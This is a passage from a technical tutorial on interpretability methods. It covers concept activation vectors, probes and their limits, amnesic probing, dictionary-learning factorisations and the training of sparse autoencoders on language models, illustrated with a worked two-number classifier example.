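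The choice of classifier can have an equally large effect. Return to the random counterexamples, and suppose that within each group the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation. A direction that separates the groups well should give less weight to the noisier number. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the difference of means and the best separating direction as two ends of one family, which we can write as

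w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages, Σ is the covariance within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much that covariance affects the direction. With a very large λ, the direction is that of the difference of means, (1, 1), and the derivative is 0.71. With λ = 0, the direction is (0.25, 1) and the derivative is −0.49. The derivative changes sign at λ = 2.

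A probe's weights are chosen to detect the concept as well as possible, which may involve canceling noise, as with the two sensors described earlier. The difference of means describes how activations differ when the concept is present, which seems closer to what the derivative is meant to test. The two are often similar in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in a Llama and a Qwen model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the averages were 0.99 and 0.98. For honesty, they were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more. The paper suggests that logistic regression, a common kind of probe, may be better in such cases. That makes sense for detecting a concept, but less sense for measuring its influence. Wenkmann and Garreau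 found that the difference of means gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computation.

Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could detect colours throughout an image network, and detected objects and people more accurately in later layers. A concept can't be tested at a layer before the network has computed it, and at the very end of the network the derivative may have the same sign for every input. It is therefore worth trying several middle and later layers.

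A transformer also has an activation for every token. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) uses only the activation of the classification token in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) computes a derivative for each token and weights it by the attention that token receives from the classification token.

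### When the direction is not the concept

The first check is to train the CAV again on a separate set of examples and compare the two CAVs. A low cosine similarity is a clear warning that the CAV may be unreliable. The derivatives need comparing too, because two CAVs with a high similarity can still give opposite TCAV scores. The two intensity directions above, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.37, 0.93), do this with a similarity of 0.92.

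A user can also check a CAV by sorting new inputs by their similarity to it and looking at both ends of the list. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the direction reflected suits and ties. For the intensity direction, a user might find that the top sentences all contain exclamation marks.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when two concepts are hard to separate. The researchers trained a network on generated images of simple shapes, with striped triangles as one of the classes. When colour and shape were independent, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for that class across several layers. The researchers then changed the training images so that triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" now also had a high score, although the class didn't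 depend on colour and the network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly. The "red" and "triangle" CAVs had become more similar, so the score for one included some of the effect of the other.

A table of cosine similarities between all the CAVs reveals this problem if the user includes the concepts most likely to be confused. In the joy example, those would include at least intensity, happiness and informality. Nicolson and colleagues also found negative similarities between concepts that can't occur together, so their "red" direction partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

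The same check exposed a problem in a melanoma classifier. With random images as counterexamples, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised their accuracy to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often had the most similar CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two concepts shared a set of counterexamples. They concluded that neither version could produce meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts, even though many scores were consistent across layers.

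Results from different layers can also contradict each other. In the network trained on shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although a linear classifier could recognise shapes with over 93% accuracy at both layers. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues calculated the share of layers scoring above the random baseline and rescaled it so that 1 means all layers give the same result and 0 means they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for a standard image classifier, but 23% and 14% of the concept–class pairs, respectively, scored 0.5 or less.

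Perfect agreement between layers is unlikely for a mathematical reason. Adding a vector at one layer has the same effect, for every input, as adding another vector at a later layer only if the layers between them compute a linear function plus a function whose output doesn't change when the first vector is added to its input. Real networks are unlikely to do this. *GCAV* (2025) addresses the disagreement by learning one overall concept vector and translating it into each layer. This makes scores easier to compare, but it may hide that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. When layers disagree, reporting the results from all of them is safer.

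### Probes outside their training data

Text probes can also pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. One safeguard is a control task, which trains the probe on a random label for each word type. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well just by memorising which words go with which label. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that it has found the concept.

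A harder test uses examples from a different source than the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to estimate language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance fell by 37.9% on unseen collections, apparently because the probes had learned cues from the language and topic of the texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes for truth have failed even on negated statements.

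*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe for harmful requests separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well on two successor models as on the model it was trained on, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Anyone using one as a monitor would have to reset its threshold and measure the false alarms on their own data.

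### Two uses on language

*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) applies TCAV to classifiers that detect abusive posts. The classifiers were fairly reliable on explicit abuse in new domains but missed new kinds of implicit abuse, such as subtle anti-Asian hostility during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers defined explicit and implicit abuse as two concepts and used the classifiers' sensitivity to each to explain this gap. They also developed a measure of how explicit a post is and used it to find implicitly abusive posts worth adding to the training data.

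*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses CAVs to look for bias in models that grade second-language speakers. It reports potential bias only if a linear classifier can recover an irrelevant property from the activations and that property's direction aligns with the gradient of the predicted grade.

### Readable but not used

A probe can read information from the activations even if that information doesn't affect the output, as in the earlier example of a sentence's tense. A TCAV derivative gives some evidence that the model uses a concept, but it only predicts the effect of a very small change to the activations, along a direction that may also represent other concepts. Removing the information and checking whether the output changes is a more direct test.

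For a single direction, the removal is a projection:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Doing this with the first intensity direction turns (2.2, 1.6) into (0.3, −0.3) and lowers the joy logit from 2.8 to 0.9. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this repeatedly in BERT's final layer. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what was left, until no classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

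In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the six tests with methods that change the activation less. The original method removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, which would damage almost any other information in it. Mean projection removes only one direction per label, based on differences between group averages. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal, with the random control in brackets. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%.

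| Property removed | Probe accuracy | After repeated removal | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 61.9% (89.7%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 12.3% (56.5%) | 65.4% (93.9%) |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% (12.3%) | 79.5% (94.0%) |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% (92.6%) | not tested |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% (93.8%) | not tested |
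| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% (93.9%) | not tested |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance. The gentler methods confirm that BERT uses part of speech, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. For the 12-label version, the drop in accuracy shrinks from 32 percentage points to 7 with mean projection, and to 4 with LEACE, a related method that provably removes all the information a linear classifier could use.

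The phrase-boundary result has two limits. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than removing random directions did. They also note that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last one.

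*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar gap in small transformers that process nested brackets. Linear probes could decode the nesting depth, the distance between brackets and the bracket due to be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the bracket due to be closed made performance collapse.

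The gap also appears in full-sized language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

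A poor probe result can be misleading too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. It found that changing the activations of object patches in the middle layers affected the predicted count, even though linear probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from the same patches, but changing their activations no longer affected the prediction.

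## Finding concepts without labels by factorising activations

TCAV can reveal that the joy classifier responds to intensity only if someone already suspects this and collects intense sentences. Unsupervised methods don't require such a guess, because they find a set of directions that can reconstruct many activations.

### Codes times a dictionary

These methods use the same split as Kůr and colleagues, with an encoder h before the chosen layer and a predictor g after it, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). The user runs many inputs through h and stacks the activations into a matrix A, with one row per input. The method then approximates A as a product of two matrices:

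A ≈ ZD

Each row of D is a direction, and together the rows form the dictionary. Each row of Z contains the codes for one input, which are the amounts of each direction needed to rebuild its activation. Most methods minimise ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The user can also pass a rebuilt activation to g and check whether the prediction stays the same.

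In the two-number classifier, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2.2, 1.6) then has codes 1 and 2:

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

With the plain axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the codes are 2.2 and 1.6, and the fit is also exact. But for the same sentence, the second concept supports joy with one dictionary and counts against it with the other. The joy logit is twice the activation's first number, minus its second, so each unit of (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.4, and the second concept contributes 0.8 to the logit of 2.8. With the plain axes, the second concept contributes −1.6.

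For any invertible matrix M of the right size, ZD = (ZM)(M⁻¹D), so every dictionary has infinitely many alternatives that fit equally well. A good fit alone can't identify the concepts, so each method has to add constraints to choose between dictionaries.

### What each constraint does

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods for image classifiers solve this same problem under different constraints. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme to text classifiers and included two more methods, singular value decomposition (SVD) and independent component analysis (ICA).

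| Method | Constraint | Effect on the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each input has a code of 1 for one direction and 0 for the rest | Every input has exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Perpendicular directions, after subtracting the average activation | Best fit for a given number of directions, but codes can be negative |
| SVD | Perpendicular directions, without subtracting the average | Similar to PCA, but the first direction often resembles the average |
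| ICA | Codes as statistically independent as possible | Directions can overlap, and codes can be negative |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in Z or D | Concepts can only add up, so they tend to resemble parts |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes the codes, and few are non-zero | The dictionary can have more directions than the activation has entries |

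With k-means, the directions are the centres of clusters. Suppose two clusters are centred at (2.0, 1.5) and (1.0, 0.5), the averages for intense and random sentences in the TCAV example. The activation (2.2, 1.6) belongs to the first cluster, so k-means rebuilds it as (2.0, 1.5) and the joy logit becomes 2.5. A cluster is easy to illustrate with examples, but it can't represent degrees of intensity or a sentence that is both intense and formal.

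PCA can't find the pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), because they aren't perpendicular. Its negative codes are also hard to name, since they mean "less of this than average". Subtracting the average can also hide a concept that every picture shares. In an example from Fel and colleagues, if every picture in the dog class shows a dog's head, the head doesn't vary, and PCA may miss it. In the usual implementation, ICA begins with PCA and then chooses new axes within the same subspace, so the two methods rebuild activations equally well. Any difference in how meaningful their concepts are comes from the choice of axes.

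Both dictionaries work under NMF for (2.2, 1.6), but activations from other sentences can rule one of them out. Rebuilding (0.5, 2.0) from (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would require codes of −1 and 2.5, and NMF codes can't be negative. The plain axes still work, with codes of 0.5 and 2.0. More varied data can therefore narrow the choice, though several dictionaries often remain.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are their results for the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier:

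| | Relative error | Share of codes equal to zero | Change in directions between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

They recommend NMF as a compromise, which seems reasonable because it fits almost as well as PCA and is much more stable. But none of the methods reconstructs the activations closely, and a user who looks only at the named concepts won't see what the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

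An advantage of perpendicular directions is that their contributions don't overlap. In the example, the squared length of the rebuilt activation is 1² + 2² + 2 × 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 7.4, and the last term, 2.4, belongs to neither concept alone. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore argue that the angle between two directions is an incomplete measure of interference. They multiply the cosine of the angle by the average product of the two codes. If the two concepts never occur in the same sentence, their measure is zero whatever the angle.

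A dictionary with more directions than dimensions adds a further ambiguity, because the same activation can have several codes even when the dictionary is fixed. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the activation (2.2, 1.6) can have the code (1, 2, 0) or (2.2, 0, 1.6). Both are exact and use two directions. Many SAEs penalise the sum of a code's entries, which would favour the first code because its sum is 3 instead of 3.8.

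*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives a classic condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2s, no activation can have two different codes that each use at most s directions. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent. The three directions above have a spark of 3, which is enough for s = 1 but not for s = 2.

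We don't know the true concepts in a real network, so we can't compare a dictionary with them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes checking whether repeated runs find the same directions and codes, since a method that gives a different answer each time can't be reliably finding the true one. However, consistent results don't show that a method has found the true concepts. In the comparison above, k-means was the most stable method, although it can't represent a mixture of concepts.

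### From image segments to sentences

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which replaces TCAV's hand-collected examples with segments of pictures. ACE takes 50 pictures from one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes the segments, fills the empty space with grey and runs them through the network. It then uses k-means to group their activations into 25 clusters and keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre. After discarding clusters that come from only a few pictures, it calculates a TCAV score for each of the rest.

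For an image classifier's "basketball" class, ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball. The researchers checked 50 training pictures and found jerseys in 48. In another test, people who saw six segments identified the one that didn't belong 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. ACE had already removed the segments that fitted each cluster least well, which probably made the task easier. It also found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering had split one concept into three.

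ACE has no way to turn its clusters back into a prediction, so a user can't tell how much information the clusters lose. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) addressed this with ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. An image network's last feature map contains a list of numbers for each position in the picture, and ICE uses each list as a row of A. It rebuilds the feature map from the codes, runs the rest of the network on it, and counts how often the predicted class stays the same.

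With 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA preserved the most predictions, NMF came close and k-means was worst. However, people found PCA's concepts harder to recognise than NMF's. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the rebuilt version as the classifier. With 30 or more concepts, this lowers accuracy by 2–5%, but the explanation then exactly matches the model in use.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, applied NMF to rectangular crops, since image networks often see crops during training but rarely see grey-filled segments. CRAFT uses the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. To find the codes z for a new picture, it keeps the dictionary fixed and solves

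minimise ‖h(x) − zD‖², with no negative entries in z

CRAFT can also map which pixels produced each code. When a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", the two main concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, and the maps showed where each appeared.

CRAFT's other addition is to split concepts that are hard to name into sub-concepts. A late layer may have merged several properties, so CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for the unclear concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. People asked whether the original concept or a sub-concept better matched a crop chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. In an odd-one-out test, sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61% to 67% among laypeople. The increase among machine-learning experts, from 70% to 75%, was not statistically significant.

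*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapts CRAFT to text classifiers, using whole texts, sentences or clauses instead of crops. It excludes single words and pairs of words because their meaning is usually too unfocused to explain much. To find which words support a concept, it applies occlusion to the concept's code instead of the class score. If removing "thrilled" changed the activation to (1.2, 1.6), which gives the joy logit of 0.8 from the earlier occlusion example, the codes would go from 1 and 2 to 0 and 2, so "thrilled" would support only the first concept.

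Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL on a classifier trained only to predict whether a beer review was positive overall. They looked for concepts that matched the passages people had marked in 994 reviews as describing appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47, compared with 41 for the best of five methods that train a model specifically to select explanatory passages. The researchers used the marked passages to choose the best concept for each aspect, so the result shows that matching concepts existed, but not that a user could have found them without the annotations.

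### Concept cones

Codes in k-means, NMF and SAEs are never negative, so a dictionary can only rebuild activations that are sums of its directions with non-negative weights. These sums form a cone. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cone is the wedge between 0 and 53 degrees.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extend this description to concept bottleneck models. A bottleneck calculates its concept scores as σ(Wh(x) + b), where σ maps each number to the range 0 to 1. Each row of W is a direction linked to a named concept, so the rows also define a cone. In this account, supervised and unsupervised methods differ in how they choose the cone, with bottlenecks using concept labels and dictionaries using reconstruction.

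Rocchi and colleagues write that the codes are non-negative in all the unsupervised methods they list, but their list includes dictionaries with perpendicular directions, as in PCA, and these can have negative codes. A bottleneck's directions, like a probe's weights, help to detect a concept and may partly cancel noise, whereas a dictionary's directions are used to rebuild the activation. A dictionary may therefore have captured a concept even if its direction doesn't match the bottleneck's.

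Rocchi and colleagues use the bottleneck as a partial reference. An SAE may find many concepts that nobody labelled, but they expect a few of its directions to combine into each of the bottleneck's. For each bottleneck direction v, they find non-negative weights α that minimise

‖v − αD‖² + λ × (sum of the weights)

where λ controls how strongly the method favours small weights. Coverage is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals.

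The two intensity directions from the TCAV example illustrate this when λ is zero. The first, (0.71, 0.71), is inside the wedge, so its coverage is 1. The second, (0.37, 0.93), which came from using calm, cheerful sentences as counterexamples, is just outside. Its closest match in the wedge lies along (0.6, 0.8), so the second direction's coverage is 0.93.

Three other measures compare the concepts more directly. Alignment averages two correlations, one between the directions and one between the codes across the data. R² measures how well a linear formula can predict the bottleneck's scores from the SAE's codes. F1 measures whether the 20 strongest concepts for an input agree. As a check, the researchers compared trained SAEs with untrained ones that had random weights. These are the results on ImageNet for three image networks:

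| Network and SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| ViT, trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| ViT, random | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2, trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2, random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The trained SAEs did better than the random ones on every measure except coverage, where the random ones did much better. Random directions are spread widely, so their non-negative combinations can reach almost any point. In a plane, for example, non-negative combinations of three directions 120 degrees apart can reach every point. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that users should consider the measures together.

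The results also count against their central hypothesis. Coverage directly tests whether the SAE's cone contains the bottleneck's directions, and it was about 1% for two of the three networks. The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that SAE codes contain much of the information in the bottleneck's scores, but even that depends on the data. On a set of bird photographs, the R² for ResNet-50 was 0.96 with a trained SAE and 0.85 with a random one, so a high R² alone is weak evidence that training found meaningful concepts.

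Rocchi and colleagues also found that enlarging the dictionary to about twice the number of activation entries improved coverage and R², with little benefit beyond that. Allowing more non-zero codes raised R² and F1 but made individual directions less similar to the bottleneck's. All the experiments used image networks, so the best settings for text may differ.

### Choosing a layer, a text unit and a dictionary

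For a classifier, the layer just before the output is a sensible place to start. When Fel and colleagues tested each block of ResNet-50 in their 2023 comparison, the last one generally gave the best results. At that layer g is usually linear, so each concept's contribution to a logit is its code times a fixed number, as in the example. In ConSim, Poché and colleagues used the same layer for text models, but they note that evidence from image networks may not apply to text. If a concept is unclear, it is worth looking for its parts in an earlier layer, as CRAFT does.

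NMF works only on non-negative activations, which most transformer layers don't produce. To get them, Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU to RoBERTa's classification head and then trained the model on the task. Poché and colleagues modified two other models similarly. The explanation then describes the modified model, which matters if the original is already in use. For an unmodified model, Poché and colleagues recommend SAEs. They suggest ICA as the simplest option because SAEs are harder to train.

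The choice of text unit affects which concepts can appear. One activation per review gives broad concepts such as overall mood, while sentences or clauses are more likely to separate praise for the acting from complaints about the plot. Small datasets may not contain enough examples, so the ConSim experiments added fragments by splitting texts at punctuation marks. Token activations give many more rows and can reveal concepts tied to particular words, but explaining a prediction about the whole text then requires combining the token codes.

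ACE, ICE, CRAFT and COCKATIEL build a separate dictionary for each class. This keeps each dictionary small, but it makes classes hard to compare, because "intensity" in the joy dictionary and "intensity" in the anger dictionary may be different directions. ConSim uses one dictionary for all classes, which is better for finding out whether the classifier uses the same intensity concept for joy and anger.

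There is no standard number of concepts. ACE started with 25 clusters per class, Jourdan and colleagues tried 10 and 20 concepts, and Poché and colleagues tried 3 to 500 for a whole task. In the ConSim experiments, the best number was often very high, partly because the explanations showed only the most important concepts. When the number increases, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds new ones, but NMF recalculates the whole dictionary, so a concept already named may shift or split. It therefore makes sense to choose the number before naming the concepts. Large dictionaries are also slow to fit with the classical methods, and some of the ICA and NMF runs in ConSim timed out.

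## Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model

The trained encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes all the codes with one matrix multiplication and a simple non-linear step, whereas NMF has to solve an optimisation problem for each new activation. The SAE's faster encoding makes it practical to fit dictionaries with thousands or millions of directions to billions of activations.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing an SAE. They chose it partly for its speed and partly because they were concerned that a more powerful method might find structure in the activations that the language model couldn't use. An SAE has much the same design as a feed-forward block, so the model could plausibly detect any structure that the SAE can.

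### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation h, the encoder gives feature i the code

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the direction used to detect feature i, and dᵢ is the dictionary direction that the decoder adds when the feature is active. The vector b is a fixed offset, and cᵢ controls how strong the signal must be before the feature becomes active. A negative cᵢ removes weak readings caused by overlapping directions, as subtracting 0.31 did in the pentagon example.

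In the original design, training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which favours small codes and pushes many of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each dᵢ must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the codes smaller, without changing the reconstruction (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

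The loss doesn't include the language model's output, and the two-number classifier shows why this matters. Suppose an SAE uses (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) as both its encoder and decoder directions, has no offsets, and keeps only the strongest feature. For the activation (2.2, 1.6), the scores are

(1, 0): 2.2

(0.6, 0.8): 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.6

The SAE keeps the score of 2.6 and rebuilds the activation as 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). The error, (0.64, −0.48), has a squared length of 0.64, which is less than 9% of the activation's 7.4. But the joy logit falls from 2.8 to 2 × 1.56 − 2.08 = 1.04, because the error points almost exactly along (2, −1), the direction in which the logit rises fastest (cosine similarity 0.98). The training loss weights errors in all directions equally, even though some change the classifier's output much more than others.

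Keeping both scores would make the reconstruction worse. It would be (3.76, 2.08), with a squared error equal to 36% of the input's squared length, because the two directions overlap and the SAE counts the overlap twice. Using separate encoder directions, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), gives codes of 1 and 2 and an exact reconstruction.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions in the encoder and the decoder, partly to halve the memory needed and partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction represented the feature. Later SAEs usually start with matching directions and let them diverge during training.

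### Shrinking codes, and the designs that avoid it

The L1 penalty makes codes too small. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only direction available. The loss for a code z is then

(2.6 − z)² + 0.64 + λz

which is smallest at z = 2.6 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the code is 2.4 instead of 2.6, and the joy logit falls further, from 1.04 to 0.96. A lower λ would shrink the code less but would also let more features fire. Google DeepMind (2024) describes this as a conflict between detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are.

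Gated SAEs split the encoder into two parts. The first determines which features are active, and the second estimates their strengths. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part.

A JumpReLU SAE leaves a score unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. If both thresholds in the example were 2.4, the score of 2.6 would stay the same and the score of 2.2 would become zero. The loss penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their scores. Moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change that number, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and training has to use an approximation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target number of active features.

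TopK SAEs keep only the k highest scores, so they need no sparsity penalty and there is no λ to tune. The one-feature example above is a TopK SAE with k = 1. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that TopK SAEs had lower error than the original design for the same number of active features, and were comparable to Gated SAEs. The drawback is that k is the same for every token, so a comma gets as many features as a technical term.

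BatchTopK relaxes this by choosing the highest scores across a whole batch. With k = 64 and 4,096 activations, it keeps the 262,144 highest scores, so some tokens get more features than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) objects that several high scores may reflect redundancy rather than a more complex input. In its version, a small extra network predicts how many features each input needs, and the loss penalises an average above a set budget. Training uses a soft cut-off, then switches to a hard one near the end, because otherwise the SAE could pass information through features with tiny but non-zero weights.

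Matching pursuit picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. In the example, it first picks (0.6, 0.8) with a code of 2.6, leaving (0.64, −0.48). The direction (1, 0) then scores 0.64 instead of 2.2, because the first step has already accounted for the overlap. The reconstruction after two steps is (2.2, 2.08), which has a relative squared error of about 3% and gives a joy logit of 2.32. The steps have to run in sequence, which makes the method slower.

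Matryoshka SAEs address the tendency of broad features to split or develop gaps as the dictionary grows. Their loss includes the reconstruction error from several nested parts of the dictionary, such as the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000, and all of them. The smallest part has to reconstruct activations on its own, so its features tend to represent general concepts, leaving more specific ones to later features. This works with any of the selection rules above. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that Matryoshka training helps find more useful concepts, but McDougall and colleagues list whether it resolves splitting as an open question.

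The choice among the newer designs probably matters less than their number suggests. McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU as only a slight improvement on the alternatives, and they are now less interested in new SAE designs than in using SAEs on real problems. The L1 penalty may also still be useful. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that adding an L1 penalty to TopK made GPT-2's most important features far more consistent between training runs, while changing sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

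### From text to a trained dictionary

To collect training data, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record an activation for every token. The activations can come from the residual stream, the output of an attention block or a feed-forward block. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features that weren't yet specialised for predicting the next token. A middle layer is another common choice.

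The training text should resemble what the language model will process when the SAE is in use. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues started with SAEs trained on ordinary text and continued training them on conversations. This was faster than training new SAEs from scratch, and it makes the original and chat versions easier to compare. They took the user prompts from public datasets and had the Gemma models write the responses.

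Activations can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, which would change the balance between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. McDougall and colleagues therefore divide all the activations at a given site by one number, so that their mean squared length is 1. They then adjust the SAE's weights so that it works on the original activations. Gao and colleagues instead scale every activation to length 1, which also removes differences in length between tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a further step, discarding extremely long activations. In two of the Qwen models, these occurred most often at the first token of a text.

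Dictionary sizes range from about twice the number of entries in the activation to more than a hundred times as many. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The number of tokens needed for training to converge also grew with the number of features n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times as many features would need about four times as many tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each feature would eventually receive almost no training signal.

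The training loop is fairly ordinary. Gemma Scope 2 used batches of 4,096 activations and the standard Adam optimiser, rescaled every dictionary direction to length 1 after each update, and gradually raised the sparsity penalty over the first 50,000 steps.

The main complication is features that stop firing. A feature with a code of zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. If it is off for every input, it stays off. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they found that up to 90% of features died. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to detect activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues used two other measures:

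- They started each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction.
- They added a second loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever error the active ones leave.

With these changes, only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead. The Qwen team used the same extra loss with a weight of 1/32 and reported almost no dead features by the end of training.

A feature can also fire too often to have a useful name. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for frequent firing and eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

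### What the training measures can hide

Researchers usually report three measures when they publish an SAE. The first, L0, is the average number of active features per token, which indicates how much a person would have to read to follow one activation. The one-feature example has an L0 of 1, while recent SAEs for language models typically have values between 10 and 150.

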